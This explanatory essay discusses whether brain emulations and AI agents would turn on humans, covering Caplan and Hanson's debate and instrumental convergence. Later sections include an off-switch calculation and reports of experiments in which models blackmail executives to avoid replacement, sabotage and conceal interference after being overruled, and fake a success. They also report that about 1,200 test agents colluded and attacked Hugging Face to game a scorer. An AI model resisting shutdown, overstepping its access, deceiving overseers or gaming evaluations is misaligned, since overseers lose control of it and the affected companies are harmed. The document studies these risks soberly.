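They also suggest, though less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. With many people's scans in storage, engineers might be able to start hundreds of different ems at about the same time, so no one person's copies would dominate. They recommend open research and open-source software if people can keep the computers secure. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because thieves would have the software as well as the hardware.

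### Caplan's arithmetic

In his Econlib review, Caplan disputed Hanson's prediction that humans would retire comfortably, arguing that a small risk per generation becomes a large one when generations pass quickly. He supposed that each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, and put the chance per human year at around 40%.

If *p* is the chance in one generation and *n* is the number of generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

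*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.005, the result is about 40% only if *n* is about 100. Caplan did not give a value for *n*, but he noted that in Hanson's scenario ems experience millennia in one human year. A hundred generations of 25 years each would take 2,500 subjective years. At the thousandfold speed of Hanson's typical em, only 40 such generations would fit in a calendar year. The table shows how much the result changes with the speed and the starting guess.

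| Em generations, at 25 subjective years each | Total risk at 0.5% per generation | Total risk at 0.05% per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (one year at 5 times human speed) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 40 (one year at 1,000 times human speed) | 18% | 2% |
| 100 (one year, as Caplan's result implies) | 39% | 5% |
| 200 (two years at the same rate) | 63% | 10% |

Caplan offered no evidence for the 0.5% chance per generation, so the 40% total illustrates his argument and should not be treated as a forecast. But 0.5% isn't obviously too high. It amounts to one expropriation every 200 generations, or 5,000 years, and human groups have seized each other's land and goods much more often than that. To keep the total risk under 1% over 100 generations, the chance per generation would have to be below one in ten thousand.

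The formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. Much of the risk might instead depend on facts that stay the same, such as whether the legal system is sound or whether the first ems were well chosen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that em society is unstable, with a 5% risk in every generation, and a 90% chance that it is stable, with no risk. The first generation's risk still averages 0.5%, but the total after 100 generations is only about 10%, because expropriation never happens in the stable case. For any given average risk at the start, this kind of uncertainty lowers the total. But if em society does turn out to be unstable, expropriation is almost certain within those 100 generations.

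The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it started at 0.5% and halved with every generation, as ems and humans got used to shared institutions, the total would never exceed about 1%. If it grew by 2% of its value each generation, as ties to humans weakened, the total after 100 generations would be about 79%. Ems would live among other ems and rarely talk to humans, so growth seems at least as plausible as decline.

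The yearly risk also depends on whether it accumulates at the ems' speed or in calendar time. An em could plot, persuade and draft laws at its own speed, but seizing land or power stations would require vehicles, robots and soldiers that move at ordinary speed. If the whole risk depended on calendar time, 0.5% per 25-year generation would come to about 0.02% a year. The actual risk is presumably between that and Caplan's figure, and nearer to Caplan's for property that exists only as entries in a computer. Most of what Hanson expects humans to live on, such as shares and bonds, is of that kind.

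Since Caplan expected ems to be docile, he was attacking Hanson's picture of em society and was not predicting a massacre.

### Hanson's "reasonable hope"

Hanson called human retirement "a reasonable hope". He argues that people today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone else uses, and partly because they have many social ties to retirees. Ems might spare humans for the same reasons, if they shared those systems with humans and kept up direct ties with them. Older ems who could no longer compete would be vulnerable in similar ways, which would give other ems a reason to uphold the rule against killing retirees and taking their savings.

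In his reply to the review, Hanson said he had meant this as less reassurance than Caplan took from it. He said he could offer few guarantees, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what came afterwards. Hanson's reply did not dispute Caplan's arithmetic, and Caplan then asked whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

Shared law would give humans some protection, but a majority can sometimes rob one group without making everyone else fear for their own property. Edward I expelled the Jews of England in 1290 and took their houses, and English property law survived. Ems could tell humans from em retirees at least as easily as the English could tell Jews from Christians, so they might expect to confiscate human property without endangering their own. Hanson's argument works best if human and em property are so entangled that nobody could seize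 one without ruining the other, for instance if human savings financed the companies that ran the ems.

Caplan argued elsewhere in his review that rich human owners would remain in charge of the em economy, as shareholders are of a company. Hanson answered a similar point from a reader by asking how much control shareholders really have over public companies today. Managers who know the business much better than its owners can pay themselves well and tell the owners little. Scientific American's article predicts that clever uploads would work out how to take all of the humans' income, and that humans would go extinct unless the uploads chose to support them.

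Caplan and Hanson debated the subject at the Soho Forum in October 2016. Caplan reported in Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30% and was not sure what he had actually said. An upper limit allows for a much smaller risk. Spread evenly over 100 generations, a 30% risk would be about 0.36% per generation, which is not far below the figure Caplan supposed. Hanson's limit also covers only extermination, and ems could take people's property without killing them.

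### Losing control by consent

Humans might also hand over control to ems that meant them no harm. Suppose a widow talks every evening to an emulation of her husband. It remembers their wedding and asks her not to let the company delete it. She would probably campaign for a law against deletion, and plenty of voters might agree with her. The em would not need a new goal, since most people already want to go on living and to keep what they earn.

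Ems could then gain rights one step at a time. A court might decide that an existing law on personhood covers ems, which could immediately give them claims to wages, property and a fair hearing. Companies might support legal personhood because an em that can sign contracts is also one they can sue. Each step could be fair on its own merits, and would be hard to reverse.

Voting would be the largest step, and there is no agreed way to count a population that can copy itself. An em that doubled 26 times would become 67 million people, more than the electorate of most countries. Giving each copy a vote would reward whoever had the most hardware. But if all the copies of one original person had to share a single vote, that would seem unjust to copies that had lived separate lives for centuries of their own time.

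If the poor ems in Hanson's economy could vote, they would have a motive to tax humans' investments heavily, even if they hated no one. Many humans in their position would vote for such a tax.

Shared values might even count against humans. An em could perhaps live well on a little electricity, while a human needs land, food, medicine and clean air. Voters who cared equally about everyone's welfare might decide that the resources for one comfortable human could support many happy ems, and might stop paying for new humans or let humans' share of the world shrink. Humans already limit what they will spend to extend one person's life. But a very rich em society could support every human for a negligible share of its income. Ems might do so out of loyalty to their ancestors, respect for old property rights or the kind of affection people have for historic towns.

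Refusing all rights to ems would avoid this route but would leave them with the grievances of slaves. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Precautions against one danger can make the other worse, since pay and freedom would give an em less reason to rebel but more power. One compromise would be to let ems govern themselves in separate jurisdictions, with no vote over human territory. That might satisfy ems who only wanted to be left alone, but the em of an ambitious politician would probably want more, and human voters would have no army as fast as the ems to enforce the border.

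## The argument that emulations without goals of their own would be safe

Almost every way in which an em might turn on humans starts from something the scanned person already wanted, such as money, office, survival or an end to pain. An em that wanted only what people told it to want would have none of these motives. The argument that such an em would be safe has three premises:

1. An em threatens humans on its own account only if it pursues something that conflicts with their needs.
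2. An em that pursues only assigned goals pursues nothing that conflicts with human needs.
3. Engineers can build ems that pursue only assigned goals and still do the work people want from them.

So ems restricted in this way would not threaten humans.

The conclusion should also include the words "on its own account", because the premises cover only harm that an em would start by itself. Premise (3) also concerns only what engineers can do, and a company that found unrestricted ems more productive might build those instead.

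The restriction that burdens an owner least would stop an em only from acquiring new final goals and judging its assignments, leaving it free to plan and interpret. Planning alone casts doubt on premise (2), because an em that plans sets itself subgoals that nobody assigned. The next section tests that premise, and the four after it test premise (3). Those four cover whether intelligence can work without forming goals, the evidence from brain injuries and animal experiments, the selection of obedient people, and the alteration, resetting and supervision of ems.

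### Keeping the intellect

Tom West, commenting on Caplan's 2016 review at Econlib, proposed a simple way to get the ems that premise (3) requires: "Keep the intellect, eliminate self-awareness." He wrote that this would solve the problem of motivating or fearing ems, and found it "almost ridiculous" that people might emulate a whole brain without knowing how to suppress its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that can be removed while the rest keeps working. West agreed, but replied that nobody was close to emulating a brain either. He could not imagine anyone doing so without understanding every component vastly better, especially with an endless supply of ems to experiment on.

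Engineers could copy a brain without knowing what each connection does, so emulation might not bring that understanding. Hanson's answer is therefore strong for the first ems. It would be weaker later, because an experimenter could copy an em, disable one circuit, test the copy and start again with a fresh one thousands of times, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. Experimenters might find a removable part or learn that there isn't one, but either way they would damage thousands of minds that might be able to suffer.

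West was probably also wrong to choose self-awareness as the thing to remove. A dog seems to have little self-awareness but still guards its food. An em without self-awareness might stop brooding over its treatment but still avoid pain and grab what it wanted. Consciousness raises a similar problem. When Caplan wrote in July 2016 that ems wouldn't really be conscious, a reader named Dan Hill asked which component of a human mind the engineers would leave out.

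Mark Bahner, another commenter, doubted that capable computers would have human vices. He listed machines from ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to Siri and Watson as steps towards human ability, and thought it very unlikely that designers would reach full human capability and reproduce envy, greed and prejudice at the same time. In a comment on Caplan's July post, he recalled telling Hanson that it made no sense to build a computer with such faults. Hanson had insisted that an em without them wouldn't be an em, and Bahner replied that ems were "a bad deal". He also expected many people to demand legal rights, such as a minimum wage, for a complete copy of a human. He thought manufacturers would then do better to build computer-driven cars than ems with a talent for driving.

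This argument mainly supports building something other than an em. Hanson's reply depends partly on how "em" is defined, since an em without greed would no longer be a faithful emulation but could still be a modified one. Whether anyone could make one depends on how brains work, and neither man offered evidence on that.

### Ambition as a product of evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended the general version of the argument for years. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his 2015 complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker gives a longer version in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as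 wanting something." Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, so in human brains reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker regards this as a fact about one species of primate, and he sees no reason why machines that people design, which have no such ancestry, should want to enslave anyone.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't give it the urge to. As evidence, they cite other clever animals, such as Asian elephants. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance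 either. LeCun and Zador infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Comparing male and female elephants is useful because they presumably have similar intelligence and want different things. But the comparison is evidence only about dominance. A female elephant still wants to stay alive and protect her calf, and an emulation with the same desires could have serious disputes with an owner who planned to delete it or its friends.

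These arguments are about AI that engineers design, and they suggest that a faithful emulation would have goals of its own. LeCun and Zador call the goals of survival and reproduction instincts "hardwired" deep in the nervous system, which a scan would copy. Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that only a fully Darwinian process can give a creature "teleological autonomy", meaning purposes of its own like those humans have. Such a process produced the human brain that an em would copy. On Pinker's account, too, an em would inherit the goals that evolution bundled with human intelligence.

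Supporting premise (3) requires evidence that engineers can separate the parts of the bundle, which Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting things does not provide. Speaking and breathing are different activities, but a person without lungs cannot talk. Intelligence and drive might depend on each other as closely, or they might lie in largely separate tissue, as the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins believes, with intelligence in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. An employer would also need more than a mind without ambition, because, as *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay on LeCun's argument, notes, an intelligent entity with no aims at all might "just idly sit there".

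Selection could also start again after the scan. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warn that AI capable of evolving might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Ems would meet most of the conditions for evolution, because they could be copied and would change with experience. If some ems came to enjoy being copied and were good at persuading their owners to copy them, there would soon be more ems like them, even if no em had wanted to be copied at first. An owner could prevent this by making every copy from the same original file, but the copies would then lack whatever later ems had learned.

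### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with an ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone. Pinker declined, but restated his position in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He still considered most such scenarios "preposterous", including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, he still thought that these scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight and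 human control.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's claim that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. He replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this progress continue past the human level. He also listed times since 2019 when Pinker had underestimated the next models. Alexander has a much better record than Pinker of predicting capability, but that does not settle what goals a capable machine would have. His argument about capability matters even less for emulations, because everyone in the debate already grants that they would have human ability.

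The ending of *AI 2027*, which Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is more of a problem for his diagnosis. The AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases biological weapons because it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment". It doesn't need to enjoy dominating anyone to do this, just as a developer can drain a marsh without having anything against the frogs. If such a motive can arise from an ordinary assignment, removing evolved ambition would not be enough to make premise (2) true.

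LeCun has also remained unworried. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, reports that he thinks AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Other sceptics reject the idea that machines will have ambitions but accept that people could misuse them. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear that AI will adopt "self-directed goals", but accepts that someone could use it to design a deadly and contagious virus.

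### Carboncopies and the human em

In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) argues that emulations would be safe because they would stay human. His argument, written for Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, doesn't depend on emulations being obedient. He is almost 100% certain that an emulation would not take over the world. He says human motivation is fickle, and someone who planned to destroy humanity for hundreds of years would get bored. He adds that a hundred copies of a person who doesn't know calculus still wouldn't know calculus, and that a criminal emulation would give itself away by buying hardware and using huge amounts of power.

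The argument from boredom is weak. An em running at a thousand times human speed could do a year of planning in less than nine hours, so it would not have to stay angry for centuries, and the police would have very little time to notice. Some people even pursue a political cause or a feud for most of their lives. Copying a person doesn't make her cleverer, but one copy could study calculus while another studied chemistry.

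Wong's reassurance also cannot be combined with the numbered argument, because the two require different kinds of em. His em is safe because it has wants of its own that compete with any evil project. An em with only assigned goals would have no wish to go to the beach, and boredom would not stop it from spending a thousand subjective years designing a weapon if its owner told it to.

Five years earlier, people at a Carboncopies workshop had been more cautious. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Koene, the foundation's chairman, raised the possibility that a lone bad actor could upload himself and become "a hegemonic god, of sorts". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, worried about very capable emulations that weren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of an em's humanity brought some other advantage. Removing an em's own goals would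 be such a change. It might make the em a better worker, but people's long experience of predicting each other would then be a poorer guide to its behavior.

### Harm done by obedient ems

Even if premise (3) is true and a company sells ems that want only to carry out their instructions, a dictator could buy them. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he worries less about AI destroying humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. LeCun and Zador expect people to use AI as a weapon, and imagine that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. They add that the robots would remain under human command and that "we will have only ourselves to blame".

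Pinker thinks such fears overrate technology. In his 2019 essay on tech prophecy, he argues that norms and institutions account for almost all the variation in freedom of thought. Inquisitors burned heretics when people still wrote with quills, and democracies have long been able to put a camera in every bedroom but have not done so. He says they lack both the will and the means to enforce such surveillance on "an obstreperous people".

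Obedient ems would supply some of those means. A secret police force needs thousands of people to listen to recordings and write reports, and some of them will leak documents, warn relatives or refuse to work. A hundred thousand copies of one loyal officer, unable to judge her orders, would do the same work with none of these risks to the regime. Pinker also argues that a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it, but an em working for a malicious owner would have that cooperation from the start.

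An owner who means well could also give a harmful order. Pinker considers an AI that floods a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting, since they require brilliant people to build an all-powerful machine and foolishly not test it. He adds that the machine would have to be a genius and still make elementary mistakes about what people meant. This second objection works better for ems than for most AI, because the em of a dam engineer would know that nobody wanted the town flooded. If it interpreted its orders by what its manager meant, it would open the gates.

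But a manager may mean exactly what she says and be wrong. She might misread the flood forecast and order the em to hold the level until morning. A human engineer could refuse or call the manager's superior. An em that could not judge its assignments would hold the level, unless an earlier assignment told it to put safety first. Mistakes could also go further before anyone caught them. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, calculated that an owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary em's work only once every three or four years of the em's time, which he compared to the longest sea voyages of past centuries.

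Premise (2) is false as it stands, because an em that carries out a wicked or mistaken order pursues something that conflicts with human needs. A defender could restrict the premise to harmless assignments, but then someone would have to make sure that all assignments were harmless.

Mass unemployment is a more direct test of premise (1) because it could happen without anyone giving a harmful order. Suppose a human bookkeeper charges $40 an hour and an em does the same work for $2, on hardware far cheaper than today's. The em wants only to balance the books and its owner wants only to save money, but the bookkeeper still loses her living. If this happens in every trade, people without savings will depend on charity or the state. Hanson himself expects humans to lose the ability to earn wages. Docile ems would make the problem worse because they would never strike or ask for a raise. Caplan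 expects most ems to be docile slaves and thinks that humans would be "fabulously rich and safe", but this would be true only of humans who owned a share of the ems or received some of the proceeds.

ChrisA, a commenter at Econlib, argued that nobody would be worse off even if a small group owned all the ems. If the owners refused to trade with everyone else, life would go on as before. If they traded, both sides would gain, and if they gave things away, everyone else would gain even more. But without trade, a bookkeeper could not go on as before if her customers had included the owners, who would no longer need her. The owners could also outbid her for land and electricity, which ems and their factories would need in large amounts.

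A defender of premise (1) can reply that the em does none of this harm "on its own account", because the dictator, the careless manager and the lack of a decent welfare system are to blame. That is a fair use of the phrase, but it makes the premise true almost by definition, because it assigns every other harm to somebody else. The argument would then rule out at most one danger, that an em turns against humans for reasons of its own. Ruling that out would still matter a good deal, since most of the takeover scenarios start that way.

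## How an assigned goal leads to goals nobody assigned

Premise (2) might fail even if people gave ems only harmless assignments, because some of the subgoals that a planner works out for a harmless task may conflict with what people need. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully.

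### Subgoals that serve almost any task

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so allowing that would serve its goal very badly. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that the robot would try to stop people unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, but adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

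Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it stops working, so it has a reason to protect itself even though nobody programmed it to.

Bostrom turned such examples into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He calls a subgoal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival usually qualifies. An em that can't finish its task today can do more to complete it if it is still running tomorrow. It therefore has a reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own life.

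Resources help with most tasks too. With more processor time, an em bookkeeper could check every invoice twice. A modest goal does not necessarily limit how many resources would be useful. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to recount them, and then to check the count, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had a better use for its time.

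A planner also has a reason to keep its present goal. Suppose an em's only final goal is that the company closes its books every month, and nobody else is available to do it. The company wants to move the em to sales after three months. Over a year, the books would be closed twelve times if the em stayed but only three times if it moved, so judged by its present goal, it has a reason to resist. An owner who tried to correct a badly chosen goal by assigning a new one could find that the em resisted because of the first. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, the most precious part of a system, because a malicious change to it could turn all the system's later behaviour against its current goals.

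The owner could instead assign the single goal of doing whatever she currently asks. New orders would not then threaten the em's goal. But the em would have a reason to steer her toward easy requests, and perhaps to stop the company from replacing her with a more demanding manager.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful. People fill in their tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An em with no ambition or fear of death could likewise work out that it needed to stay switched on.

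### The off switch

Some simple numbers show when a planner would interfere with its own off switch. Suppose an em values a finished task at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would prevent this but cost the em 0.02 in time and effort. Its two options are worth:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

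disable the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

So the em disables the switch. Let *p* be the chance of a shutdown and *c* the loss from preventing it. Disabling the switch is worth 1 − *c* and leaving it alone is worth 1 − *p*, so disabling is better whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.02, the em leaves the switch alone when the chance of a shutdown is below 2%. Changes to the goal or the situation can also reverse the choice.

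| The em's goal and situation | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task; 10% chance of a shutdown | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Finish the task; 1% chance of a shutdown | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Finish the task only if the owner still wants it; 10% chance of a shutdown | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| The same, but half of the shutdowns would be accidents | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Finish the task; 10% chance of a shutdown, but a copy would then finish it nine times out of ten | 0.99 | 0.98 |

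A low risk of shutdown offers less protection than the second row suggests if the em has a long job. Suppose it has 100 tasks and a 1% risk of permanent shutdown during each. It will complete only about 63 on average. Disabling the switch once, for 0.02, would let it complete all 100.

In the third row, the goal includes the owner's consent. The em assumes that she would switch it off only if she no longer wanted the work. If it disabled the switch, it would always finish, but nobody would want the result in the tenth of cases where she would have switched it off. Disabling the switch would therefore lose it 0.02 and gain it nothing, however likely a shutdown is. Russell and his collaborators have proposed building machines on this principle. A machine that is unsure what its owner wants, and believes that she knows better, has a reason to let her switch it off.

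The fourth row shows how this protection can fail. If half of the shutdowns would be accidents, such as a cleaner pulling out the wrong plug, the em can rescue work that its owner still wants. It gains 0.05 by doing so and loses only 0.02. An em that thought its owner often made mistakes could reason the same way about her deliberate decisions. She could prevent this by making the task count only if she had agreed to any change to the switch. The em would then have to ask her, but it would also have a motive to mislead her into agreeing unless its goal ruled that out too.

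The last row applies particularly well to ems, because their owners could easily copy them. An em that cared only about the task should not mind which copy finishes it. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents in general, since they can duplicate themselves, may care little about the survival of one particular copy, though they still care about the survival of their goals.

### Objections to the thesis

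Some critics say a machine would never consider its off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Utrecht University, argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options that its designers gave it to search. A chess program with more computing power would search through more chess moves, but it would never consider the plug in the wall, because unplugging isn't a move in chess. This is a good objection to Omohundro's chess robot if the robot is an ordinary chess program in a robot body. It doesn't apply to ems, because the people scanned to make them would already know what an off switch does.

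The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a more general objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that leave it with more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list. Roughly speaking, a randomly chosen desire might just as easily be for a world in which the agent no longer exists as for one in which it does. He concludes that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak at best.

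Gallow's result counts against claims about all possible minds. It applies less to ems with assigned goals, because employers don't choose tasks at random. They assign work that an em must keep running to finish, and most of that work goes better with more time, money or computing power. The biases that Gallow does find could also cause trouble, because an owner who wants to be able to reassign an em or shut it down needs it to accept a different goal or fewer choices.

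Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources if it has no easy way to do so or if it faces rivals of similar power. The first ems would be in that position because they would be few, slow and extremely expensive to run, but this might make them safe only for a time. Bostrom warns that an agent can cooperate while doing so serves its goal and turn hostile as soon as its situation changes, so years of good behaviour would not prove that an em's goal was harmless.

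An agent may also have reasons to change its goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. An em might accept such a change if its owner would not run it otherwise. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a less reassuring example, in which an agent gives itself a desire to take revenge, even when doing so leaves it worse off, to deter anyone who might harm it.

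The best reply on behalf of ems is that a human em would have scruples and habits that the planner in the table lacks. Most people who learn they are about to lose their jobs look for new ones or complain to their friends. It doesn't occur to them to sabotage the company, and many would refuse if someone suggested it. Suppose that betraying its owner's trust would be worth −*s* to the em. It would leave the switch alone if *s* were more than *p* − *c*, which is 0.08 in the first example. If the chance of a shutdown rose to 60%, *s* would have to be more than 0.58, so a scruple that was strong enough on an ordinary day might fail under pressure. Someone who would refuse whatever the stakes does not have this problem, but people have few such absolute rules.

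Human employees sometimes work out harmful means to an assigned goal. Between 2002 and 2016, to meet sales targets the bank had assigned, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The staff presumably had ordinary consciences, but they also had jobs and pay to protect. An em without goals of its own would not care about those for their own sake.

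### The blackmail experiments

AI agents based on language models offer some evidence about how a capable system pursues a task when something threatens to stop it. The best-known tests come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated offices. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a fictitious company assigned each model a business goal and let it read sensitive information and send email. The model then received a series of messages showing that it was under threat. The researchers discouraged it from discussing the threat with its human colleagues and gave it a chance to reach its goal by misbehaving.

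In the main scenario, the model received information that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, though according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4's figure comes from a text-only version of the test. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

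The researchers also built a scenario in which the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to do this when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goal. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

The researchers wrote that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real office would usually offer other options. A company therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often its own agents would resort to blackmail.

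*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets the experiments as confirming Omohundro and Bostrom. In its account, an assigned goal leads to convergent subgoals, which produce self-protective behaviour once the model has tools and understands its situation. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper about AI agents and crime, similarly says that in many runs the agent defended its earlier goal against the company and its possible replacement.

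One variation fits this explanation only partly. According to a press report, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, the researchers also tried a replacement with the same goal as the current model. A planner that cared only about the goal would have had little reason to object, as in the last row of the table. Blackmail became less common, as expected from the arithmetic, but it did not disappear. The models may have doubted that the replacement would do the job as well. They may also have imitated the many humans in their training data who didn't want to die or lose their jobs. The report also says that some models misbehaved more often when the harmful option was corporate espionage.

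Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests with newer models. They looked for other failures in new simulated workplaces, and ran each of 12 models 20 times in a scenario set at an AI company. The agent had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent's manager had overruled the objection, and the experiment was about to begin.

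Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it made the experiment do nothing and then reported a success. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed interference in 200 runs, but each sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. The rate of this ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using the rates to rank the models.

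This experiment is poor evidence for instrumental convergence because the agents judged an assigned task and overruled it out of concern for another model, rather than acting to protect the task. The result suggests that today's AI agents are not examples of minds that want only what people tell them to want.

Another scenario from Lynch and colleagues resembles the case of the em bookkeeper. The founder of a failing startup asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy up a list of the company's assets by removing a $35,000 payment to himself. The model removed the payment and wrote a misleading reply to an investor who had questioned the figures, but it refused to invent a board approval for the payment. In another run, the same model warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop, so an owner could not have relied on it either to obey or to be honest.

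### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the task the agents were given and why they went beyond it.

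OpenAI had assigned the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent received a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had a task they could not complete honestly.

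About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many stopped trying to solve their own tasks and looked for a general way to get a passing score on impossible ones. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and got better internet access. Around 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main goal was to understand how the automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

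The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
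| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row looks a lot like the acquisition of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting to share. The agents already knew how to work out the data they had to submit, but thought the scorer would reject it because they had not obtained it in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check how the data was obtained, so the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone. A planner's subgoals depend on its beliefs as well as its assignment, so a false belief could lead to subgoals that surprise even an owner who chose the assignment with great care.

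Other behaviour fits the theory less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have no reason to do this while it could still pass. Some volunteers believed they could no longer pass, but others simply wrote of helping their "peers". One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, and they may also have treated one another's requests as instructions.

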